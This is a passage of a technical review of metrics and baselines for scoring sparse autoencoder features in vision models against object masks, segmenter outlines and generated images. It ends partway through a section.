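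Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a random point is too weak a baseline. Zhang and colleagues included a method that always points at the centre of the image. It hit 69.5% of the time on the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, where the annotations were boxes, and 27.7% on COCO, where they were masks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established saliency method, scored 68.1% on VOC with one of the networks, slightly below the centre point. The best result in the comparison was 85.1%.

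The results also include a harder subset of images, in which the category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The centre point's score dropped to 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO. These are the images to use for testing a feature, because a feature that fires on whatever is in the foreground can do well on the easy ones.

Small implementation choices can also change the score. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, got slightly different scores from the original ones and traced the difference to having resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Their own maps could also have several equally high points, and they averaged the positions. If a picture has two dogs, that average can land on the grass between them. When an SAE latent doesn't fire anywhere on an image,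 all 256 patches tie, and common software then returns the top left corner. The researcher should either count such images as misses or leave them out, and should report which.

Because the pointing game uses one point per image, it ignores the rest of the map. A variant measures how much of the map's total value lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}$$

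where $a_i$ is the value of the map at position $i$. *Score-CAM* (2019), which proposes a saliency method of the same name, calls this the energy-based pointing game and uses boxes instead of masks. It leaves out images in which the object fills more than half the frame. The eight methods it compares score between 36.3% and 63.7%. A completely uniform map would score the box's share of the image. Since the comparison does not include that baseline, it is hard to tell how good the lowest scores are.

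Strong activations dominate the mass share. If a feature has the value 10 on two dog patches and 0.5 on twenty patches of carpet, its mass share is 20/30 = 0.67, but its precision above zero is only 2/22 = 0.09. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much the weak activations affect the rest of the model.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built from rendered scenes, uses the mass share and a rank score. If the mask has $K$ pixels, the rank score is the share of the map's $K$ highest pixels that lie inside the mask. The firing region and the mask are then the same size, so precision equals recall and the highest possible score is always 1. The rank score can't be used on images without the labelled thing, where $K$ is zero, so it doesn't count a dog feature's mistakes on photographs of cats.

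### A head feature scored against a dog mask

Suppose a dog covers 40 patches, 8 of them on its head, and a feature fires on exactly those 8. Its IoU with the dog mask is 8/40 = 0.20, which looks poor, but its precision and mass share are both 1.0, and it scores a hit in the pointing game. Its IoU with a "head" mask would be 1.0.

Quite different features can get the same IoU on that image:

| The feature fires on | Precision | Recall | IoU |
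|---|---|---|---|
| the 8 head patches | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| the whole dog and 160 other patches | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 40 patches, 13 of them on the dog | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

IoU alone cannot distinguish a clean part detector from a feature that fires on most of the picture or one that is misplaced. F1 doesn't help, since it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$ and so ranks features in the same order. Precision and recall together distinguish all three. *CLEVR-XAI* objects to IoU on similar grounds, because a classifier may well rely on only part of an object.

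The pointing game and the mass share have the opposite problem. The head feature gets a perfect score for "dog" on both, and would also get one for "animal".

### Two tests for the scores themselves

A good score should be highest for the correct description and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this requirement into two tests and applies them to 18 scores.

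That paper uses "precision" and "recall" the other way round. It treats the neuron's activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so its "recall" is the share of the firing region that lies in the mask. This report keeps to the definitions used so far.

Their introductory example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" gets 1 on every score. "Animal" also gets a precision of 1, because everything the neuron fires on is an animal. "Dog" gets a recall of 1, because the neuron fires on every dog. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both other labels, with 1 compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.50 for "animal".

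The missing-labels test takes the correct label for a neuron and deletes a random half of its positive entries. The extra-labels test adds positive entries at random until there are twice as many. Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues count only drops of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes a test if it drops by that much for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly and are active on between half and one in ten thousand of the inputs.

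The table shows the results on real neurons for some of the scores. The verdicts also take the simulated neurons into account.

| Score | Fell after labels were removed | Fell after labels were added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (their "recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Recall (their "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
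| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |

Five of the 18 scores pass: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Most of the failures come from rare labels. If a label covers 0.1% of the inputs, which is how rare SAE latents often are, deleting half of it changes the accuracy of a perfect neuron by only 0.0005, because nearly all the inputs counted as correct have neither the label nor any activation.

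The reversed terms also affect average precision. The usual version, in which the mask is the truth and the threshold on the feature varies, is the paper's *inverse* AUPRC. The version that passes converts the neuron's activation to yes or no and varies a threshold on the label, which makes little sense for a mask of zeros and ones. The usual version gets a borderline verdict, but it fails only on simulated neurons that are active on about half of all inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels for such a neuron makes nearly every input positive, so any ranking scores close to 1. Few features one would compare with a dog mask are active that often, so the borderline verdict is less serious than it looks.

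Precision remains popular partly because it takes little work to measure. Raters only need to look at images on which the feature fires, as in the study that Bau and colleagues used to check their labels. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the pointing game or the mass share, but both must fail the extra-labels test, because enlarging a mask can never turn a hit into a miss or move any of the map's value outside it.

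Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it a lot. IoU also passes, but it may only barely pass when the threshold is strict. Suppose a feature fires on 0.5% of the pixels, all inside a label that covers 5%, so its IoU is 0.10. Deleting a random half of the label only lowers the IoU to 0.09. If the deleted half happens to include none of the pixels where the feature fires, the IoU rises to 0.20. With a threshold this strict, IoU tends to pick labels that are too narrow.

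In a second experiment, the team measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct description they knew. Most of these neurons were in a model's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and IoU 0.81, while the usual average precision scored 0.69 and precision alone 0.67. Hidden features may behave differently from final-layer neurons, so this is weaker evidence than the two label tests. It still supports adding the correlation between activation and mask, which needs no threshold and is easy to compute.

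### Small objects on a patch grid

Even a perfect feature loses points if the objects are small compared with the patches. Fong and Vedaldi measured object sizes in 8,000 COCO images, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. The logarithm of the area roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 7.51 and a standard deviation of 1.28. The median area is therefore about 1,800 pixels, or seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels. About one object in six is smaller than two patches. Many convolutional networks have a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 pixels per cell, so the median object is smaller than two cells.

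A square object 24 pixels wide has an area of 576 pixels. If its top left corner coincides with the corner of a 16-pixel patch, it fills that patch, half of two others and a quarter of a fourth. A feature that can only fire on whole patches gets its highest IoU by firing on the first three. The overlap is 512 pixels and the union is 832, so the IoU is 0.62. If the object is centred on a patch instead, it fills that patch and only thin strips of its neighbours. Firing on the one patch is best, and the IoU is 256/576 = 0.44. For a square object 160 pixels wide, the IoU can reach 0.84 even when the object's edges run through the middle of patches.

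A feature for "tennis ball" may score half as much as one for "bus" purely because of the patch grid. Shrinking the mask to the grid hides this problem without solving it. A small object centred on a patch would then occupy exactly one patch, so the feature would score 1 if it fired only on that patch, and much lower if it missed that patch or also fired on others.

One can measure the loss for each label by converting the masks to whole patches, scaling them back up, and computing the IoU between the result and the original masks. This IoU closely approximates the best score that any feature on that grid could get. Running the model on larger images, if it accepts them, makes each patch cover less of the object and raises this limit.

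### Which scores to report together

No single number covers all of this. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports several side by side. Among them are IoU, equivalents of precision and recall, and "samples coverage", the share of the images with the label in which the feature fires somewhere inside the mask. For a feature and a label, a useful minimum would be:

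- precision, recall and IoU at one stated threshold
- $p$ and $q$ on the images that count, from which readers can work out the ceiling and the chance level
- average precision next to its chance level $q$, or the correlation between activation and mask
- samples coverage
- the best IoU that the patch grid allows.

The pointing game is worth adding only with the centre-point baseline, and preferably on images where the object is small and has company.

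These scores are more informative together than separately. For example, a "dog" feature might have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.18, which gives an IoU of 0.18. If its samples coverage is 0.90, it fires on a small part of nearly every dog, and the next step is to try labels for parts, such as "head" or "snout". If its samples coverage is 0.15, it doesn't fire on most dogs at all, so it may respond to one breed or one pose. A feature with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.95 would have almost the same IoU, but it probably represents something broader, such as "animal" or "fur".

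Researchers should fix the threshold before they compute the scores, or tune it on images that they then exclude from scoring. The best of twenty thresholds will look better than it is, and the problem grows when researchers also search over thousands of features.

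## Matching features to labels and setting baselines

To find an SAE's latent for "bed", a researcher scores all of its thousands of latents against the bed masks and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, even if every individual score is correct.

Suppose no feature is related to the label. The label applies to 5 of 1,000 images, and each of 16,384 features fires on 10 images at random. On average, a feature fires on 0.05 labelled images. But about 14 features will fire on two, and there is a one in nine chance that some feature fires on three. If we count images instead of patches, the best F1 is therefore at least 2 × 2/(10 + 5) = 0.27. The corresponding IoU is 0.15, well above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

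Luck matters less with more data. If the label applies to 500 of 100,000 images and each feature fires on 1,000, the best feature fires on about 16 labelled images by chance, and its F1 is only 0.02. The problem is therefore worst for rare labels. Counting patches instead of images doesn't help much, because the 40 patches of one dog are almost the same observation.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives a bound on the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of every candidate lies within

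$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the value it would have on unlimited data. Here $m$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of examples in the union of firing region and mask. The theorem is about searching through labels for one neuron, but the argument also works for searching through features for one label. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 500$, the margin is 0.06 for a single candidate and 0.12 for 16,384. With $n = 50$ it is 0.37 for 16,384 candidates, which makes most scores meaningless. The bound assumes independent examples, so $n$ should be closer to the number of images than to the number of patches.

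The same paper proposes repeating the search on many resampled copies of the probe dataset and reporting a set of possible labels for each neuron. If "bed" is the best match on 60 of 100 copies and "pillow" on 35, a researcher would report both.

### Choosing on one split and scoring on another

The simplest remedy is to split the images into two parts, choose the feature on the first and compute its score on the second. In the example with 1,000 images, the lucky feature would on average do no better than any other feature on a fresh sample. It would fire on an average of 0.05 images out of the five labelled ones, and its F1 would fall from 0.27 to about 0.007.

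All patches from a photograph have to go in the same part of the split. Otherwise, a feature that happened to fire on the dog in that photograph will score well in both parts. Researchers also have to choose the layer, the SAE's sparsity and the threshold using the first part only.

Splitting the images makes it harder to find the best feature for a rare label. If "chandelier" appears in only ten images of the first part, the search may miss a good chandelier feature and choose a worse one. The score on the second part is then a fair estimate for the chosen feature but too low for the best one.

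Splitting the data also doesn't remove patterns that appear in both parts. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a feature that fires along the top edge of every image will match "sky" better than chance on any split.

### Shuffling masks between images

To estimate how well the search would score by chance, researchers can give each image the masks of another randomly chosen image and repeat the whole search. The activations stay the same, so the model does not have to run again. Doing this many times gives a null distribution, the range of best scores to expect if the features had no connection to the labels.

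*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out this kind of test for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to predict emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_b$ the score in shuffle $b$ of $B$, then

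$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the shuffles that did at least as well. If the best "bed" feature scores 0.31 and none of 99 shuffles exceeds 0.09, $p$ is 1/100. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or 0.048 for 20 shuffles.

Testing 150 labels requires a stricter cut-off. Dividing 0.05 by 150 gives 0.00033, and reaching a p-value that low takes at least 2,999 shuffles. It takes less computation to record the highest score over all labels in each shuffle and accept only real scores that exceed 95% of those maxima. It makes sense to do this separately for common and rare labels, because rare labels have the noisiest scores and would otherwise set most of the maxima.

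Each mask has to move as a whole, which preserves its size, shape and position. Shuffling individual patches would turn the masks into scattered dots that a feature firing on connected regions could hardly match, so the null would be too easy to beat.

A feature could agree with masks through position alone. *Sparse Groundings*, a 2026 benchmark for claims about visual representations, includes a probe that uses activations of SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model, to predict which cell of a 7 by 7 grid contains an object. With activations from the patches that the object covers, its accuracy, averaged over the cells, is 0.991. With activations from the same patches of a uniform blank image, it is 0.998, so the activations evidently encode position. A feature that only tracks position would score about as well on masks from other images as on the right ones, so the shuffle can detect it.

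However, shuffling masks across the whole dataset also breaks the link between objects and scenes. A feature that fires on everything in a bedroom will therefore easily score higher with the real "bed" masks than with the shuffled ones. Shuffling masks only among bedroom photographs is a stricter test, which the feature passes only if it fires where the bed is in each image.

Earlier work dealt with chance in simpler ways. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* uses a version of IoU that penalizes the overlap random activations would produce. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) points out that small positive IoU scores may be random, and tests whether a unit's activations differ between images with and without the concept. That test covers only one unit and one concept. Among 16,384 features unrelated to a concept,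 about 820 would have a p-value below 0.05, so the p-value of the best-matching feature needs to be corrected for the number of features searched.

A small p-value is evidence only that a feature matches a label better than chance. On a large dataset, an average precision of 0.03 can be highly significant even though the feature is useless as a detector.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

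A match can also be real even if training the model or the SAE contributed little to it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was in the input and survived a pass through random layers. The same probably holds for simple visual properties such as colour, so a "sky" feature might appear in an untrained vision transformer.

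The SAE needs its own control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder weights. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well individual latents pick out known concepts.

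These results are for text, but the same control is easy to build for images and masks. If an SAE with frozen random directions reached an average precision of 0.28 and the trained one reached 0.31, most of the trained SAE's score would be due to the vision model and the search.

### k-means, PCA and two kinds of SAE

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* makes one of the most careful comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patch vectors from the last layer of a large DINOv3 model, all computed from ImageNet photographs. They used the ADE20K labels only for evaluation.

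For every pair of latent $i$ and class, the team fitted a logistic probe with just two parameters. It predicts the probability that a patch belongs to the class as

$$\sigma(w z_i + b)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The latent whose probe had the lowest error on the training split became the match for that class, and the team scored it on the validation split.

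One alternative was k-means, which sorted the patch vectors into 16,384 clusters. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The team also trained a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild each vector from just the first few latents and from successively larger groups that include them. This pushes general features towards the start of the dictionary.

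| Method | Reconstruction error | Active per patch | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.619 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.352 | 256 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.612 |
| SAE | 0.460 | 64.1 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.702 | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.450 | 0.808 |

Coverage is the share of classes whose matched feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. The four methods' shares correspond to 4, 12, 63 and 68 of 151 classes. ADE20K has 150 object classes, so the extra class is presumably for unlabelled patches. A random ranking would have a mean average precision of about 1/151, or 0.007, since the classes divide all the patches between them. All four methods beat that, but only the SAEs have a usable feature for a large share of the classes, and even they lack one for more than half.

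Reconstruction error does not predict these results. PCA has the lowest error and covers 12 classes, while the Matryoshka SAE has the highest and covers 68. The difference between the two SAEs is less clear, because their mean average precision differs by only 0.006 and the standard SAE does better on a measure based on the probe's error (0.425 compared with 0.402). They also differ tenfold in how many latents are active per patch, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the Matryoshka training.

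The baselines could have been stronger. The search had only 256 PCA candidates, and the team tried only one number of clusters for k-means, 16,384. With a few hundred, each cluster would cover more of an object and might match it better. The comparison also lacks an untrained SAE. But a tenfold gap in mean average precision between k-means and an SAE with the same number of features is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the team chose the features on one split and scored them on another.

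### Why k-means clusters look pure

The purity column would lead to quite different conclusions, because k-means (0.795) scores higher than the standard SAE (0.748), even though k-means covers only 4 classes and the SAE covers 63.

The team defines a feature's purity as the largest share of its 16 most active patches that have the same label, whatever that label is. Patches outside those 16 don't affect it. An average k-means cluster contains one patch in 16,384, so a class that covers 1% of all patches would fill about 164 average-sized clusters. If that class is "car", a cluster that contains only the lower corners of car windows has a purity of 1 but a recall of about 1/164. Its average precision for "car" is about 0.016, barely above the chance level of 0.01.

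High purity is also easier to reach on large uniform regions. If a feature's 16 strongest patches all come from one wall, they share the label "wall" whatever the feature encodes.

Top-patch precision measures how consistently a feature matches its label in the patches where it fires most strongly. It doesn't measure how much of the labelled thing the feature covers, so a dictionary can score higher by splitting concepts into very narrow features.

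The paper's examples also show a problem with the matching, since the best k-means cluster for "person" fires on roads. One possible reason is that the weight $w$ can be negative, so a feature can lower the probe's error slightly by marking places without people. Researchers who match features with probes should check the sign of the weight or allow only positive weights.

### Body parts of fish, and larger models

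The same team trained Matryoshka SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish. They then compared the SAEs' features with masks for ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, on 4,600 other photographs from the FishVista dataset. Mean average precision was 0.610 and purity was 0.931. Coverage was 0.90, meaning that nine of the ten parts had a matching feature.

These numbers look much better than the ones for ADE20K, but the task is also easier. Fish photographs resemble each other. There are also only ten parts, so each one probably covers a larger share of the patches, which raises the average precision a feature gets by chance. The team reports no k-means or PCA scores for the fish.

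Parts that covered more patches had higher average precision. The team concludes that rare structures are harder to recover and may need more data or better algorithms. But some of the effect may come from how average precision is calculated. If a feature separates two parts from their surroundings equally well, the rarer part still gets the lower average precision, because the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms per correct patch. The coarse patch grid also hurts results most for small parts such as eyes.

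On ADE20K, mean average precision depended far more on the layer and model than on whether the SAE was standard or Matryoshka. In the large DINOv3 model, it rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24. At the last layer, it was 0.203 for the small model, 0.312 for the medium one and 0.319 for the large one.

### Attention maps as a baseline

*ConceptScope* compares SAE maps with attention maps from two vision-language models, which mark the image patches that a model attends to when it processes the name of a class. The SAE is trained on the activations of a large CLIP model. On 2,000 validation images from ADE20K, its maps have an average precision of 0.399 over the 150 classes. The attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT reach 0.302, and those from BLIP-2 reach 0.098.

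This comparison favours the SAE. The team used the training split's masks to match the SAE's latents to classes, with thousands of latents to choose from. For the attention maps, they took the maximum over a model's heads and averaged the result over its layers for every class, without using the masks to select particular heads or layers. Some heads and layers probably locate objects much better than others, so a fairer comparison would use the same masks to choose the best head and layer for each class. The vision-language models were given the class name, which the SAE was not, but they were not trained to outline objects with their attention.

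The result supports using SAE activations as rough masks, but it doesn't show that an SAE finds objects better than other ways of reading the same model. The natural baselines for testing that are single neurons and k-means clusters from the same CLIP layer, matched in the same way, with a linear probe as an upper limit. The CLIP features scored 0.399 and the DINOv3 features 0.319, but this isn't evidence that CLIP features match objects better, because the two studies also differ in patch size, matching rule and SAE training.

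### Other seeds and other backbones

ConceptScope's score has a standard deviation of only 0.002 across four SAEs trained from different random seeds. Individual features can still differ between seeds when the average score is stable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 activations with different seeds and reports that their dictionaries have a similarity of around 0.5, where 1 would mean that they contain the same directions.

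That paper also proposes a type of SAE that seems much more stable. But according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the runs in that comparison all started from the same k-means centroids, so they were similar before training began. A test of stability across seeds has to vary everything that depends on the seed, including these centroids.

Features that fail to reappear may not be noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that, in the language model GPT-2, unstable features concentrate in regions of activation space that reappear across seeds, and that each SAE divides these regions differently. For vision, this suggests repeating the whole search with each seed. If every SAE has some "bed" feature with a similar score, the claim that the model represents beds is better supported than a claim about latent 4,071 of one SAE.

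The underlying vision model, or backbone, usually affects an SAE's scores more than the SAE's own settings do. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, 2026) trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size and evaluated them with seven metrics. The backbone explained more than 90% of the variance on three metrics and more than 60% on five. The SAE's settings were the largest factor only for reconstruction error.

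One of the five backbones was a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. SAE features trained on its activations had no spatial structure beyond chance, whatever the SAE settings, while features from the other four backbones were strongly structured. *Sparse Groundings* also found the masked autoencoder to be the exception among six models. In natural photographs, the other five had more information about an object in the object's own patches than in any of the controls, but in the masked autoencoder, background patches had as much information about the object as its own patches did.

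The percentages depend on which models and settings the benchmark includes. One extreme backbone raises the share of variance that backbones explain, and a wider range of SAE settings would lower it. Still, a high mask score for a new SAE on DINOv2 may be mostly due to DINOv2. To credit the SAE, researchers need to compare it with other SAEs on the same backbone, and they need to test several backbones before generalizing about SAEs. If no feature of a masked autoencoder matches the dog masks, a longer list of labels is unlikely to help.

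### Several features for one label

All the searches so far allow one feature per label. If an SAE has split "dog" into several features, each covers only part of the dog and scores poorly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match each label with up to three latents instead. They work with labels for whole images, such as attributes of birds or the objects in COCO photographs, but the procedure would work on patches too:

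1. Choose the latent that best matches the label, by a version of F1 that can give precision more weight than recall.
2. Remove the images on which this latent fires from the label.
3. Choose the latent that best matches what is left, and count the combination as firing when any of its latents does.
4. Stop after three latents, or as soon as another one would not raise the combination's F1.

Suppose 40 images have the label. Latent A fires on 20 of them and on 2 images without the label, so its F1 is 0.65. Latent B fires on 18 of the same 20 and the same 2 without the label, so its F1 is 0.60. Latent C fires on 15 of the 20 labeled images that A misses and on 3 different images without the label, so its F1 is 0.52. Choosing the two best individual latents would give A and B, which together still score 0.65. The procedure chooses A and C, which together score 0.88.

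Klotz and colleagues tested this on four types of SAE, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. Combinations consistently beat single latents, and giving precision more weight worked best. But every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the original activations.

Combining latents makes chance matches more likely, and so does a larger dictionary. The team found that even an untrained SAE matches labels better as its dictionary grows, so they run the same procedure on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score. This removes some real signal along with the chance matches, because random directions in CLIP's activations carry some information about the image. A baseline with shuffled labels would remove only the chance matches, and the difference between the two baselines would show how much of the untrained SAE's score comes from CLIP.

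To check the matches, the team used an image generator to edit photographs, changing one attribute or removing one object, and recorded whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. On the bird images, SAEs with better matching scores generally also responded better to the edits. The exception was the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Its matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but its response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply.

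On the COCO images, matching scores for combinations of latents were almost uncorrelated with the response to edits across the SAEs, and scores for single latents were negatively correlated with it. Picking an SAE by its single-latent matching score on COCO would therefore tend to give one whose "umbrella" feature is less likely to switch off when the umbrella is removed.

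## Using a segmentation model or generated images when no masks exist

All the scores described so far need human masks, so they can only test labels for things that people have already outlined. This leaves out many SAE features. When Li tried to name features from object annotations, too few matched any object to run the planned comparison. But a vision-language model can describe almost any feature in words, and some segmentation models can outline whatever a short phrase describes. Together they can produce masks for descriptions that aren't in any dataset.

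### From a description to an outline

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, built this pipeline to explain an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They had trained it on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Their procedure for each feature is:

1. Average the feature's activation over all patches of each image, and keep the five images with the highest averages.
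2. Black out the patches where the feature is not active, and ask a larger vision-language model what the visible parts have in common.
3. Have a small language model shorten the answer to a phrase, such as "train tracks".
4. Give the phrase to Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text and draws boxes, and have the segmentation model SAM turn the boxes into outlines.
5. Compute the IoU between the combined outline and the firing region, and average it over the five images.

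The mean IoU over 5,000 features was 0.20. It was lowest for features described as colours (0.10) and highest for materials (0.39). The baseline of 0.005 is far too easy to beat. The team computed it on five random images per feature, and most SAE features hardly fire on a random image, so even a perfect description would score close to zero. A fairer baseline would keep the top images and use an unrelated description.

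Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used a similar pipeline but replaced IoU with the correlation between the outline and the activations. They had first tried having GPT-4o predict each patch's activation, but it could not locate things precisely enough. For neurons that respond to images, the mean correlation was 0.160 with descriptions based on top images and 0.140 with descriptions based on random images. This difference is small given how much more evidence the top images provided, although the random images also showed where the neuron was active, so those descriptions were not pure guesses.

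### Three errors in one number

A low score can now have three causes: the description is wrong, the outline is wrong, or the feature is diffuse, meaning it also fires in many other places. In a made-up example, a feature responds to branches, which cover 40 of an image's 256 patches.

| What goes wrong | Firing region | Outline | In both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description is "bird" | 40 | 30 | 2 | 0.03 |
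| The segmenter outlines the whole tree | 40 | 160 | 36 | 0.22 |
| The feature also fires weakly on 140 other patches | 180 | 40 | 40 | 0.22 |

The second feature is a very good branch detector and the third is a poor one, but they get the same score.

Shortening a description can also make it wrong. Zhang and colleagues give their small language model an example that shortens a neuron's description from "Honda vehicles or the Honda logo" to "Honda vehicles". If the neuron fires only on the logo, the segmenter will outline the entire car and the IoU will be close to zero.

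Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, measured how well models find and outline everything that a phrase names. Their main score multiplies a score for deciding whether the thing is in the image by a score for outlining it. On a set of images where three people annotated each phrase, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, an individual human 72.8, and a small version of Grounding DINO 3.3. People do not fully agree with each other because phrases can be ambiguous. For example, a "mirror" may or may not include its frame.

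Testing features depends heavily on the segmenter's ability to tell whether the described thing is in the image, because a wrong description should ideally produce an empty outline. This ability depends on training with phrases that almost fit the image. When Carion and colleagues added such phrases to the training data, the presence score rose from 0.44 to 0.68, while the outlining score stayed at about 62. A segmenter without this training may outline the most prominent object when given a wrong phrase, and the feature may well overlap that object.

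SAM 3 also accepts only simple noun phrases. It wasn't designed for descriptions like "a blurred background that creates a sense of depth", so an accurate description of an abstract feature can score worse than a crude description of a concrete one.

Zhang and colleagues checked the description stage separately. Two people judged 60 descriptions against the highlighted regions, and 75% of their judgements were favourable. The sample is small, but it suggests that wrong descriptions are not the main reason for the low mean IoU of 0.20. They also note that some explanations with a low IoU are accurate.

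### Generating images from the description

Another kind of test needs no outlines. If "branches" is a good description of a feature, pictures of branches should activate it, and an image generator can make as many of them as necessary. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed an early form of this test. They give the description to a text-to-image model, run the vision model on the generated images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and average the feature's activation over all positions in each image. The score is

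$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\#\{(a,b) : a < b\}}{n\,m}$$

where $a$ runs over the $n$ control images' average activations, $b$ runs over those of the $m$ generated images, and $\#$ counts the pairs in which the generated image has the higher value. A score of 1 means that every generated image activates the feature more than every control image, and 0.5 is chance. The usual name for this quantity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

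The way ties are counted can change an SAE latent's score. Suppose a latent fires on 30 of 50 generated images and on none of the control images. The formula above counts ties at zero as failures and gives 0.60. The standard AUROC counts each tie as half a success and gives 0.80. Papers should state which version they use.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. Correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The control images are real photographs, so if the neurons responded to the look of generated images, random names would also have scored well above 0.5.

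A description can also score low because the image generator can't depict it well. MILAN, an older method for describing neurons, often produces phrases like "white areas", and its descriptions scored poorly in this test. Kopf and colleagues think this is probably partly because such images are hard to generate.

The test shows whether images generated from the description activate the feature, but not which part of the image is responsible. A text prompt specifies what should be in the picture but not where, and the generator fills in the rest. If it puts most of its dogs on grass, a grass feature will pass the test for "dog". Averaging over positions also discards the activation map. One could keep the map and run a segmenter on the generated image, but that would reintroduce errors in the segmenter's outlines. Rendered scenes avoid these errors because they come with exact masks.

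### Describing features by steering

Ferrando and colleagues used both tests to compare ways of describing features. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Each model described its own encoder's features, either from top images or by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to every patch of a blank image. A third method adds the direction while the model sees the top images.

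If $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector of patch $j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the decoder direction of latent $k$, steering replaces it with

$$\mathbf{x}_j' = \mathbf{x}_j + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The team chose $\alpha$ using 500 features. Steering needs no image collection, and each description takes only one run of the model.

To score the descriptions, they took each feature's five top images from a separate set of 50,000 photographs. They computed the IoU between the region where the activation was above zero and an outline from SAM 2, then averaged over the five images. They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and computed the AUROC against random photographs. These are the results for SAEs trained on a middle layer:

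| Description from | Gemma 3 IoU | Gemma 3 AUROC | InternVL3 IoU | InternVL3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, blacked out | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Both, blacked out | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Both, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Combining top images with steering gave the best AUROC for both models. IoU stayed between 0.198 and 0.228, while AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.838.

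### Why the IoU barely changes

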